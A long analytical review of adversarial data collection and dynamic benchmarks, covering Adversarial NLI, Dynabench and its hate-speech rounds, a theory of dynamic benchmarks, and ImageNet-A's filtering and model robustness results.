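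Some later researchers have not relied on retraining alone to keep examples varied. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, warn that the method can produce a homogeneous dataset unless writers explore different ways to fool the model. They collected German hate-speech examples over four rounds, retrained a German ELECTRA model after each, and gave the annotators a different task every time:

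1. Write examples freely.
2. Check machine translations of English examples that had fooled the model, and write new ones inspired by them.
3. Check newspaper sentences that the model had labelled as hate speech.
4. Edit difficult examples so that the correct label changes.

To compare the rounds fairly, Goldzycher and colleagues added 800 examples to the model's original training data, taken either from a single round or from all four. On HateCheck, an independent test suite, the best single round raised accuracy by 2.8 points and the mixture raised it by 9.8. Using all 7,701 training examples raised it by 12.2, so the mixture produced most of the gain with about a tenth of the examples.

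This is good evidence for mixing examples, but it doesn't show that retraining created the useful variety, because the collection method and the balance of labels also changed with every round. About 74% of the second round's examples were hate speech, compared with 1.5% of the third's. Training on either round alone gives a model a skewed estimate of how common hate speech is, and mixing the rounds corrects that.

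### ALBERT trained on RoBERTa's mistakes

Writers in the retrained arm spent 20 rounds looking for RoBERTa's weaknesses. If those weaknesses were specific to RoBERTa, the examples should do little to help a model from another family. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training ALBERT, which was pretrained separately, on the same three datasets.

ALBERT scored 83.1% with the ordinary examples, 84.6% with those written against the frozen RoBERTa and 85.8% with those written against the retrained one. The datasets ranked in the order the researchers had hoped for, even though no writer had tried to fool ALBERT. A little under half of the total gain came from retraining, and the rest came from having a model in the loop at all.

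ALBERT gained 2.7 points in total, about half of RoBERTa's gain of roughly 5.5. ALBERT had less room to improve because it was already about four points ahead of RoBERTa with ordinary data. Comparing the percentage of errors removed partly adjusts for this. The retrained arm's data removed 16% of ALBERT's errors and 26% of RoBERTa's, so the benefit was still smaller for a different model family.

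With 979 test examples, each score has a sampling error of about 1.1 points. Some of that error cancels out because ALBERT answered the same questions each time, but the separate gains of 1.5 and 1.2 points could still be partly due to chance. The overall gain of 2.7 points is less likely to be due to chance.

The simplest interpretation is that the writers found some mistakes that both models made and others that were mostly RoBERTa's, and that ALBERT benefited from corrections to the shared ones. Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA also show a mix of general difficulty and effects specific to a model family. But a comparison of two models can't rule out that ALBERT learns less from any extra data, whichever model filtered it.

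Examples that fit RoBERTa's weaknesses especially well would be good training data for RoBERTa, but they would also make a test unfairly hard for it. Scores on the expert-written test don't measure that unfairness, because they reflect what models learned from the three datasets, not how the models would score on those datasets. To measure it, researchers would have to hold back examples from the early and late rounds of each arm, then score equally able models from several families on them. If retraining makes tests less fair, RoBERTa's disadvantage should grow faster in the retrained arm than in the frozen one.

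### No gain on other datasets, at twice the price

The expert test used the same ten passages as the training data. The retrained arm's examples gave no improvement on outside datasets, including MultiNLI and HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Kaushik and colleagues' original doubt remains, because models learned more about the ten passages over twenty rounds, but there is no evidence that they learned NLI better in general. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), which also studies when further rounds stop helping, cites both experiments as evidence that adversarial collection does not necessarily improve performance or robustness.

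The small number of passages also limits the findings about variety. When people write 1,100 statements about one passage, repetition is a serious problem, and a retrained model can do a lot to reduce it. Results from ten passages can't show whether retraining would add more or less variety in a dataset with thousands. It might add less, because new subject matter would already provide much of the variety, or more, because writers would have more material with which to find new weaknesses.

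Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. The 26% reduction in errors comes from comparing datasets of equal size, so it overstates the advantage for a builder with a fixed budget, who would have to choose between about ten retrained rounds and 20 ordinary ones. *Dynabench* predicts that costs will rise over successive rounds, because writers need more attempts to fool a stronger model.

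A second model can reduce the time needed to collect examples that fool the filter model. Kiela describes a reading-comprehension experiment in which a generative model suggested questions to the writers. When the model also suggested answers, the median time per example was 44 seconds, compared with 56 seconds for ordinary collection without suggestions. About 6% of the examples fooled the filter model and passed validation, up from 0.6%. A builder who uses this method would need to measure variety again, since the suggestions come from one model and may repeat the same patterns.

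In *Learning What to Fail On*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replace the human writers with a language model. It writes new NLI examples, and the researchers keep those that the current RoBERTa gets wrong and retrain RoBERTa before the next round. They group the mistakes into clusters, such as errors with negation or numbers, and a second learning system chooses which clusters to use for training. Its choice depends partly on how different a cluster is from those it chose before, so the procedure seeks variety directly rather than relying on retraining to produce it.

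Kazoom and colleagues report that accuracy for RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, rose from 75.0% to 81.0% on Adversarial NLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. These starting points are hard to compare with earlier work, because the larger RoBERTa models that Nie and colleagues trained showed the opposite pattern, doing far better on MultiNLI than on Adversarial NLI. The two projects evidently trained or tested their models in different ways.

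Every example that survives the automatic checks is one that RoBERTa gets wrong and all three judge models label as intended. The checks keep many mislabelled examples out of the training data, but they also discard any example that both RoBERTa and a judge get wrong. A benchmark built this way would contain mainly mistakes that RoBERTa makes and the judges don't, and the judges would start with a perfect score.

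## Dynabench: a benchmark meant to keep changing

Adversarial NLI and the 20-round experiment each had a planned last round. In September 2020, Facebook launched Dynabench, an open-source website for collecting examples against successive models indefinitely. The launch announcement, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), presents the rate at which people fool a model as a better sign of its quality than its score on a static benchmark.

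Writers on the site see the filter model's answer and can look up which words most influenced it. The 2021 paper *Dynabench* reports on the first four tasks.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
| Hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

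These fooling rates are questionable. Most of the NLI examples come from the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, where writers fooled the model only 8% to 18% of the time, so 33% can't be the rate for the whole set. The team that collected the hate-speech data reports 36.6% for the same 41,255 examples.

Each round is supposed to start from the best models available, but the tasks handled this differently. The hate-speech team retrained RoBERTa after every round. The question-answering team adopted AdversarialQA as its first round, then trained RoBERTa on it and SQuAD to make the filter model for the second. For the fourth NLI round, the organisers used two models with different architectures, partly to avoid fitting the questions too closely to one of them. That round had just begun when the paper came out, so the paper has no results on whether using two models made the test fairer to other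 model families.

The sentiment team had some people edit a real review until it fooled the model and others write from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied.

### Four rounds of hate speech

The hate-speech task has the most detailed record of retraining. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) describes how 20 trained annotators spent four months writing hateful and harmless texts intended to make RoBERTa misclassify them. Before each new round, the researchers added the latest texts to RoBERTa's training data.

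| Round | Added to the filter model's training data | How the annotators worked | Texts | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 468,928 texts from 11 public datasets | Wrote freely | 11,157 | 54.7% |
| 2 | Round 1, repeated 5 times | Used a list of known weak points | 9,996 | 34.3% |
| 3 | Round 2, repeated 100 times | Took ideas from real hateful posts | 9,950 | 27.8% |
| 4 | Round 3, once | As in round 3, each with an assigned target group | 10,152 | 27.7% |

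From round 2 on, half of the texts were small edits that reversed the label of another text, for example by changing the target from a minority to "the local council". Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers. The large drop in the fooling rate after round 1 therefore reflects this new way of writing as well as retraining. But the annotators were also gaining experience, and Vidgen and colleagues think the rate may understate how much the model improved.

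The flat last step is weak evidence that retraining had stopped working. The round 4 filter model was trained on each round 3 text once for every 100 times it was trained on a round 2 text, so it may have differed little from the previous model. The researchers chose these proportions based on results on development sets.

Between rounds 1 and 3, the filter model went from making more mistakes on harmless texts to making more on hateful ones, as a share of each. In round 1 it wrongly flagged 64.6% of the harmless texts and missed 49.2% of the hateful ones. (The paper's prose swaps these two figures, but only this order fits the overall error rate of 54.7%.) In round 3 it wrongly flagged 20.5% of the harmless texts and missed 35.1% of the hateful ones.

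The mix of hateful texts changed too. The model misclassified threats only 18% of the time, and their share of the hateful texts fell from 8% in round 2 to 2% in round 4. It misclassified animosity (subtle or implicit abuse) 46% of the time, and animosity's share grew from 15% to 29%. Writers may have been abandoning the types of hate the model already detected. But the instructions also changed between rounds, and dehumanising language became slightly more common even though the model usually detected it.

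Retraining between rounds did not stop annotators from repeating themselves within a round. In round 2, some reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group it attacked, partly to exploit a weakness in the model as often as possible. The researchers then banned such templates.

They also scored every filter model on every round's test set. The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts so that both count equally.

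| Filter model | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

These test sets, unlike those of Adversarial NLI, include texts that the filter model classified correctly, so a filter model can do well on its own round.

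Which round is hardest depends on the model being tested. Round 1 was the hardest for its own filter model and by far the easiest for the later ones, which had trained on texts from that round. The first retraining doubled RoBERTa's score on round 1 but lowered its score on round 3 by three points. A model trained on round 1 alone did even worse on round 3, scoring 47.7 there and 92.2 on round 1. Training on the tricks used in one round evidently prepared models poorly for those used two rounds later.

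Every filter model was a RoBERTa, and so was every model in the comparison, so these results can't reveal a same-family penalty.

Accuracy on the HateCheck test suite rose from 60% for the first filter model to 95% for the last. This is better evidence of progress than the fooling rate because HateCheck stayed the same throughout. HateCheck isn't fully independent, however, because the weak points on the annotators' list in round 2 resemble the ones it tests.

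### What a score means when the test moves

Models scored on a static benchmark all answer the same questions, whereas a fooling rate depends on the model, the writers and the rules they follow, all of which can change between rounds. The hate-speech fooling rate moved by only 0.1 points between rounds 3 and 4, which could mean that nothing changed or that the model and the annotators improved by similar amounts. The fixed test sets help to decide between these explanations. The last filter model scored about a point higher than its predecessor on three of them and a point lower on the fourth, so it was at most slightly better.

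Comparing results from different years is therefore difficult. *Dynabench* says this is probably the main hurdle to adoption and points to WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, where researchers accept that scores from 2014 and 2016 are not comparable. The analogy shows that a field can tolerate changing tests, but it doesn't provide a way to measure progress from one year to the next.

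One remedy is to run old and new models on every round. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) added a service to Dynabench for this purpose. Developers upload the model itself instead of reporting a score, and the platform runs it. The platform can then run an old model on a test that people wrote years later, provided that the developer agreed to upload the model and someone still pays to run it.

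Dynamic benchmarks also cost more per question. According to *Dynabench*, a validated example cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. The paper argues that the extra cost could be a bargain if the tests last longer. Results on Adversarial NLI give this some support. RoBERTa passed 90% on MultiNLI in 2019, while the best of the nine models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026 averaged 77.9% on Adversarial NLI. But *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* cites earlier work in which adversarially filtered datasets saturated faster than static ones.

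A static test that can still separate very strong models is also expensive. Bowman and Dahl point out that improving from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same proportion of errors as improving from 80% to 81%, but detecting the smaller gain takes about 100 times as many questions. They estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions about how fast people work.

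New rounds clearly help against contamination in the usual sense, where test questions end up in a model's training data, because a model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet. The protection ends when the organisers publish the round, and Dynabench publishes its data partly so that developers can train on it. Once researchers freeze a round and keep using it, it is as exposed as any static test, and it still contains an unusually high share of questions that one old model got wrong.

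### Adversarial benchmark contamination

*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) introduces the term "adversarial benchmark contamination" for a different problem, a bias that arises when builders choose questions because earlier systems failed on them. The test then depends on those systems, developers build the next systems around the test, and the questions no longer represent the original task.

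Their correction starts by splitting a score by difficulty:

$$\text{score} = \sum_h p(h)\,R(h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the share of questions at difficulty level $h$, and $R(h)$ is the model's accuracy at that level. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. On a test with 80% easy questions, it scores 80%. If filtering reduces the easy share to 30%, the model scores 55%, although its ability hasn't changed. Anyone who knows the original shares can weight the two accuracies by them and recover the 80% score.

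The method needs a measure of difficulty, such as the average error of many models that predate the filtering. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues used such a measure to choose the hardest examples, added them to image-recognition tests, and report that the method works on those tests.

It also requires the hard questions in the filtered test to be a fair sample of all hard questions, and the questions that a single filter model gets wrong are not a fair sample. That model, and perhaps others in its family, will score below 40% on the hard questions it selected. Reweighting can correct for the filtered test's larger share of hard questions, but the penalty for the filter model's family will remain.

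### Bowman and Dahl's objection, and the reply

Bowman and Dahl use Dynabench as their main example of a trend they oppose. They want a benchmark on which a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a model is better at the task. A test built from one model's failures doesn't meet that standard, because it can stop covering skills the filter model has mastered and because its scores partly measure how much a model differs from the filter model. They add that any imperfect model would fail a test made up entirely of its own errors, so the failure alone is little evidence about the model.

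They conclude that collecting questions current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They would rather fix static tests directly by giving them broader coverage, more reliable labels and more questions. Crowd workers' repetitive, easy examples would still be a problem, which they admit will take significant new research to solve.

*Dynabench* appeared in the same month and addresses similar worries, though it doesn't cite them. It recommends testing new models on all rounds, perhaps with less weight on the older ones, and on any good static test. That way, skills the latest round no longer tests could still count. The paper also predicts that writers will eventually find and exploit any bias a model has.

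That second argument applies only to models in the loop. If a new filter model is bad at negation, writers can discover this and write examples that use negation. Nobody looks for the weaknesses of a model that is only tested on the finished benchmark, so the gap that Bowman and Dahl describe remains.

*Dynabench* proposes filtering with many architectures and several random seeds to reduce the risk of fitting the data to one model. It acknowledges that no one can account for models that don't exist yet, but suggests that a varied group of good models may be a close enough substitute. A footnote says that Adversarial NLI scores did not differ dramatically between models, so the problem might not be serious yet. The later five-model comparison by Williams and colleagues is evidence against this.

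The two sides disagree less about practice than their tone suggests. Bowman and Dahl would accept occasional adversarial competitions alongside an ordinary benchmark. Organisers would measure how hard it is to write valid examples that fool each of several systems. Because people would look for each system's own weaknesses, no system would gain merely by differing from a shared filter model. *Dynabench* also proposes combining adversarial examples with ordinary, preferably natural, ones. MLCommons, the industry consortium that later took over the platform, acknowledges that adversarial examples are often "unusual corner cases" that need real-world data beside them.

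### Can the rounds go on helping?

Dynabench assumes that better tests will lead to better models for as long as the rounds continue. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt examined this assumption mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. Their basic model repeats three steps:

1. Developers train a model that gets at most a small share $\epsilon$ of the current benchmark wrong.
2. Annotators find all the mistakes this model makes on the full range of relevant examples.
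3. The organisers mix the original data with the mistakes of every model so far, in equal parts, to make the next benchmark.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{D}_0$ for the original data and $\overline{\mathcal{D}}_t$ for the mistakes of the model from round $t$, the next benchmark is

$$\mathcal{D}_{t+1} = \operatorname{mix}\big(\mathcal{D}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_0, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_1, \ldots, \overline{\mathcal{D}}_t\big)$$

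The theory ignores the limits of finite samples and assumes that some classifier could classify every example correctly. It evaluates the process by a majority vote of the models from all rounds, which usually differs from the last model's answer.

If $\epsilon$ were zero, no model would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so at most one of three models would be wrong on any example and their majority vote would always be right. When $\epsilon$ is above zero, models can share some mistakes. If the original data represent the full range well, the error of a three-model vote is provably at most $11\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 1\%$, that is 0.11%, about a ninth of the 1% limit for a single round.

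The guarantees improve little after three rounds. In some cases, the vote's error never falls below $\epsilon^2/8$, however many rounds the organisers run.

The proof constructs such a case. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 800 examples and $\epsilon$ is 10%. Each of the first 20 models misses example 1 and 19 others that only that model misses. A new model with the same pattern of errors is wrong on 2.5% of the original data (20 of 800) and on 5% of each earlier model's mistakes (one of 20). Its error on any mixture of these is at most 5%, which is within the 10% that the theory allows.

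So no model has to learn example 1. The vote corrects all the other mistakes but always gets example 1 wrong, an error of 0.125%, or exactly $\epsilon^2/8$. After the 20th model, developers can reuse earlier models and stay within the limit forever. Giving the mistakes more weight in the mixture doesn't help.

The result proves only that a stall is possible. Later rounds could still reduce the error a great deal without contradicting the theorem, because $11\epsilon^2$ and $\epsilon^2/8$ differ by a factor of 88.

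Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on part of SNLI to see how often stalls occur. They used small networks and kept only examples that a base model had learned, so zero error was possible. The vote's error levelled off above zero on both datasets and tended to end higher in runs that resembled the constructed case. But the simulations gave more weight to existing examples that a model got wrong, whereas people on Dynabench write new ones.

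### Wrong labels and a more complicated design

In theory, label noise makes the problem worse. If some examples have random labels, no model can get more than about half of them right, so they keep turning up among the models' mistakes and fill the benchmark.

Suppose 5% of the original examples have random labels and $\epsilon$ is 1%. The first model gets half of the randomly labelled examples wrong, which is 2.5% of all examples, and at most another 1% among the rest. So at least 71% of its mistakes are on randomly labelled examples. Mixing these misclassified examples in equal parts with the original data raises the share with random labels from 5% to at least 38% after one round.

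Real projects have people check the labels, which the theory leaves out, but checking can't fully solve the problem if the examples themselves become more debatable. In the hate-speech project, agreement between annotators (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Vidgen and colleagues connect the drop with the growing share of subtle abuse. Experts decided the disputed cases, so the final labels were not random, but the drop in agreement fits the theory.

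Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design. The organisers run three ordinary rounds, combine the three resulting models by vote and ask annotators to find examples that the vote gets wrong. They start a second set of three rounds from the original data plus those examples, then do the same for a third set. The final answer is decided by a vote among the combined models from the three sets.

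This limits the error to $543\epsilon^3$ when the original data are representative. The guarantee is better for small $\epsilon$, but at $\epsilon = 1\%$ the limit only falls from 0.11% to 0.054%, and the design needs nine models instead of three. When $\epsilon$ is above about 2%, the three-model design has the better guarantee. The hierarchical design also has a worst case, in which the error stays at $\epsilon^3/2$.

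### Why 20 rounds did not stall at three

In the 20-round experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that adversarial examples overtook ordinary ones only after the fourth round, which may seem to contradict the theory.

The two findings apply to different conditions. In the theory, annotators reveal every mistake at once, so three rounds provide an enormous amount of information. Writers in the experiment found only some of the mistakes in each round, so later rounds could still supply new ones. The best RoBERTa still got about 16% of the expert-written test wrong, far above the tiny error rates at which the theoretical limit applies. The experiment also scored one model trained on all the collected data instead of a vote among 20 models.

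Three isn't a sensible number of rounds to copy from the theorem. It is more useful for benchmark builders to know that a mistake shared by every filter model can survive any number of rounds if it makes up a small enough part of the benchmark. Models with the same pretraining seem especially likely to share such mistakes, though the theory doesn't cover model families.

### What became of Dynabench

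The platform grew beyond its first four tasks, and *Dynatask* (2022) describes a framework for creating new ones. Facebook later handed the code to MLCommons, which reported over 1,800 registered users and more than 500,000 new examples when it set up a working group to develop the platform.

MLCommons then merged this work with DataPerf, a set of competitions on the quality of training and test data. The combined group's page, *Data-centric ML*, lists plans to support the existing tasks and add three a year, including a major one on a subject such as safety. It also lists finding a sustainable way to fund the research, which is mostly not a problem for a static benchmark once its questions are finished.

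Retraining the filter model was still in use in 2026, at least for producing training data, as in the project by Kazoom and colleagues.

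## ImageNet-A: photographs chosen to defeat one convolutional network

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gets wrong. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which recognises images by combining small local patterns. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) used it to filter an existing pool of photographs. They didn't alter the images or retrain ResNet-50 on its mistakes. The results therefore reflect one fixed filter model, without the changes of model, writers and source that complicate the text benchmarks.

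### How the filter worked

ImageNet's standard task is to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues used 200 of these, chosen so that confusing any two would be a bad mistake, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded labelled photographs from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photograph. A photograph stayed only if both versions got every crop wrong and gave the correct class a probability of at most 15%. To keep the mistakes varied, Hendrycks and colleagues allowed at most 15 photographs in which the same two classes were confused, such as Persian cat and lynx. They call this step a second round of filtering, but it is not a round in the Adversarial NLI sense because ResNet-50 stayed the same. Finally, graduate students chose clear photographs showing only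 one of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students chose 80. Keeping only the hardest photographs is much stricter than filtering with AFLite, which other researchers have applied to ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students could still classify about 90% of the final photographs correctly.

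### Most networks failed at first

Most of the scores below come from Hendrycks and colleagues. The EfficientNet-B7 score comes from *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021). The last two scores come from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP learns to match web images with their captions and classifies a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best.

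| Model | Design | Training images | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | ImageNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | Convolutional | ImageNet | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, retrained from scratch | Convolutional | ImageNet | 2.2% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | ImageNet | 2.6% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | ImageNet | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | Convolutional | ImageNet | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | Transformer | ImageNet | 28.2% |
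| EfficientNet-B7 | Convolutional | ImageNet | 38.1% |
| CLIP, best version | Transformer | 400 million web images | 77.2% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Convolutional | ImageNet and 300 million others | 84.9% |

Random guessing would score 0.5% on ImageNet-A, and ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. When CLIP came out in early 2021, the best result on ImageNet-A was EfficientNet-L2's 84.9%, about five points below the students' estimate.

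The retrained ResNet-50 recovered only two points. In AdversarialQA, retrained copies of BERT and RoBERTa gave exact-match answers to 16% to 20% of the questions the originals had missed. ImageNet-A's strict filter probably explains the difference, since a photograph that two models fail on ten times, with low confidence in the right answer, is unlikely to depend on one model's quirks.

DenseNet-121 did no better than the retrained ResNet-50, so most of the difficulty was not specific to ResNets either. ResNets may have faced a small penalty, since AlexNet scored 1.8% and ResNet-18 only 1.2%, although AlexNet is about 13 points worse on ordinary ImageNet. But scores this close to zero could not have shown a larger penalty.

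Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks share weaknesses. They found that the networks relied too much on colour, texture and background, for example by associating snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. However, the networks that failed had also learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so the weaknesses could come from the training data instead of their design.

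In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues plotted ImageNet-A scores against ordinary ImageNet accuracy for many models. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above ResNet-50's accuracy each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. On comparable test sets without adversarial filtering, models lost less accuracy at first but then closed the gap more slowly. Taori and colleagues compare the rapid gains on ImageNet-A with BERT's quick success on SWAG and conclude that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for "a specific (existing) class of models".

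The knee also fits a simpler explanation, that weaker models rarely classify correctly the images ResNet-50 gets wrong, while stronger models often do. It is often hard to tell whether a model does better because it is stronger or only because it differs from ResNet-50.

### Training on the mistakes did not help

Hendrycks and colleagues didn't run another round, but they did test whether ResNet-50 would improve after training on images it had misclassified. They fine-tuned it on 80% of ImageNet-A, and it still scored below 2% on the rest. RoBERTa, in contrast, improved from 20% to 44% on the third round of Adversarial NLI after training on that round's examples.

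The small amount of data may be the reason. Four fifths of ImageNet-A is 6,000 photographs, or about 30 per class, while the third round of Adversarial NLI had 100,000 training examples. The limit on repeated confusions also left ResNet-50 with few examples of any one kind of mistake to learn from. Still, retraining ResNet-50 on these photographs and filtering again would probably have produced much the same kinds of image as the first round.

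### Architecture, training data and size

Separating a model's strength from its other features requires models with similar ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Taori and colleagues formalise this as *effective robustness*, the part of a score that ordinary accuracy does not predict:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on ordinary ImageNet, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the harder test, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that standard models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ typically get on the harder test.

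In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, which cuts an image into patches and can relate any patch to any other. Both models were trained only on ImageNet and scored about 77% on the standard ImageNet test, but on ImageNet-A the transformer got 12.2% and ResNet-50 got 3.2%. The best training recipe they found for ResNet-50 raised its score to 6.3%, closing about a third of the gap. Training ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S did not close the remaining gap of about six points, which leaves the architecture as the explanation.

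A transformer architecture does not by itself guarantee a high score on ImageNet-A. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) lists 7.0% for ViT-B/16 and 6.1% for the larger ViT-L/16, both plain vision transformers. DeiT-S is smaller than both, but its training images were altered much more heavily, for example by blending two photographs together.

Some of DeiT's advantage also comes from design choices that a convolutional network can copy. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) describes convolutional networks that borrow several such choices from transformers but don't use attention, the mechanism that relates distant patches. These networks scored up to 14.0% on ImageNet-A, compared with 7.0% for ResNet-50 and 19.9% for DeiT-S under a longer training schedule.

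The table lists the most useful comparisons. CLIP ViT-B/32 is a smaller CLIP model, and the number after the slash is the width of each image patch in pixels.

| What changed | What stayed similar | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: ResNet-50 to DeiT-S | Training photographs, size, ordinary accuracy | 6.3% to 12.2% |
| Size: ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 | Training photographs, design | 2.2% to 6.1% |
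| Size: DeiT-small to DeiT-base | Training photographs, design | 19.1% to 28.2% |
| Data: ResNet-50 pretrained on ten times more photographs | Architecture, size | 2.2% to 11.4% |
| Data: CLIP ViT-B/32 on OpenAI's web images instead of a public set | Architecture, size, ordinary accuracy | 21.6% to 31.4% |
| Size and patch width: CLIP ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 | Training images | 31.4% to 71.3% |
| Data and training method: plain ViT-L/16 to CLIP ViT-L/14 | Size, ordinary accuracy | 6.1% to 71.3% |

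The two models in the last row are both large vision transformers and score 76.5% and 75.0% on ordinary ImageNet, yet CLIP is 65 points ahead on ImageNet-A. By comparison, switching from a convolutional network to a transformer of similar ordinary accuracy gained six to nine points.

The effects of model size and training data depend on each other, so these gains can't simply be added. ViT-L/16 did slightly worse than the smaller ViT-B/16 without extra data, but a larger CLIP with finer patches scored 40 points higher than a smaller one when both were trained on OpenAI's web images.

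CLIP also does better on ImageNet-A than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would predict. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) list an ordinary accuracy of 63.4% for the small CLIP, well below ResNet-50's. Standard models at that level score near chance on ImageNet-A, so the small CLIP's 31.4% gives it an effective robustness of about 30 points. Radford and colleagues trained a new final layer for their best CLIP on ImageNet's labelled photographs. This raised its ordinary accuracy by 9.2 points but lowered its ImageNet-A score by 1.9 points.

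CLIP learns from captions as well as from more images, and either could have helped. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compares versions trained on web images with versions trained only on captioned ImageNet photographs. Across five ImageNet-related tests, the web-trained versions kept far more of their ordinary accuracy, while the others typically lost more than half of theirs. Both groups learned from captions, which suggests that the images were the main cause.

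The web images used to train CLIP could include near-copies of the test photographs, which would make its scores misleading. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing about 139,000 training images that resembled ImageNet-A photographs more closely than anything in ImageNet did. CLIP's score fell only from 23.3% to 23.0%, so near-copies are not the main explanation for its score.

Hendrycks and colleagues had judged architecture more promising than data, because training on ten times as many photographs raised ResNet-50's accuracy by only nine points. Their larger set had 14 million photographs, and CLIP later used 400 million. EfficientNet-L2's 84.9% is further evidence that convolution was not the problem, although that network was also much larger and trained differently. The weaknesses that filtering with ResNet-50 selected for seem to occur mainly in models trained only on ImageNet.

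### Small objects in the middle of the picture

The filter also selected for small objects with cluttered or unusual backgrounds, which Li and colleagues noticed are common in ImageNet-A. They had volunteers draw a box around each object, then cropped the photographs to the boxes and enlarged them to the usual input size.

| Model | Original photographs | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the filter model) | 0.0% | 25.2% |
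| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |

Almost any change to the photographs might raise ResNet-50's score, because the filtering had forced that score to zero. ResNeXt-50 is a better check because it was not used for filtering, and its score rose just as much.

Cropping both removes the background and enlarges the object, so Li and colleagues tested ResNet-50 again with the cropped objects kept at about their original size. It scored 16.9%. By that measure, about two thirds of its gain came from removing the background and one third from enlarging the object.

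Most of the difficulty remained after cropping, since ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on normal photographs of these classes. Li and colleagues then discarded the crops that ResNet-50 could now recognise and built a new test of 3,286 photographs with less background. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, while the best network tested scored 49.6% on the full set. But this test has its own selection effect, because the same ResNet-50 filtered the photographs a second time.

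The volunteers also removed 127 original photographs that showed objects from several classes or nothing recognisable as the labelled object. For example, one photograph labelled as an ambulance contained no ambulance. These photographs made up 1.7% of the test, too few to explain the early scores.

The objects in ImageNet-A are small but centred. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) divided each photograph into a three-by-three grid and had models classify zoomed crops from each position. ResNet-50 scored up to 25 points higher on crops from the centre than on crops from elsewhere, while the difference was about one to five points on most of the other datasets. Just enlarging each photograph and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's ordinary score from 0.1% to 14.6%. A model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting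 better at recognising unusual objects.

The ten crops in the original filter may have contributed to this. The standard method takes crops from the centre and four corners of the image, plus their mirror images, with little zoom. The network would have had several chances to recognise a large object near a corner, which would have removed the photograph, while a small object in the middle would have stayed small in every crop.

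Taesiri and colleagues also report that ResNet-50 could classify 66.7% of the photographs correctly in at least one of 324 zoomed versions, and CLIP could classify 98.5%. These are not normal accuracies, because the researchers used the correct labels to choose the best of the 324 attempts. With only 200 classes, guessing a different class each time could reach 100% by the same standard.

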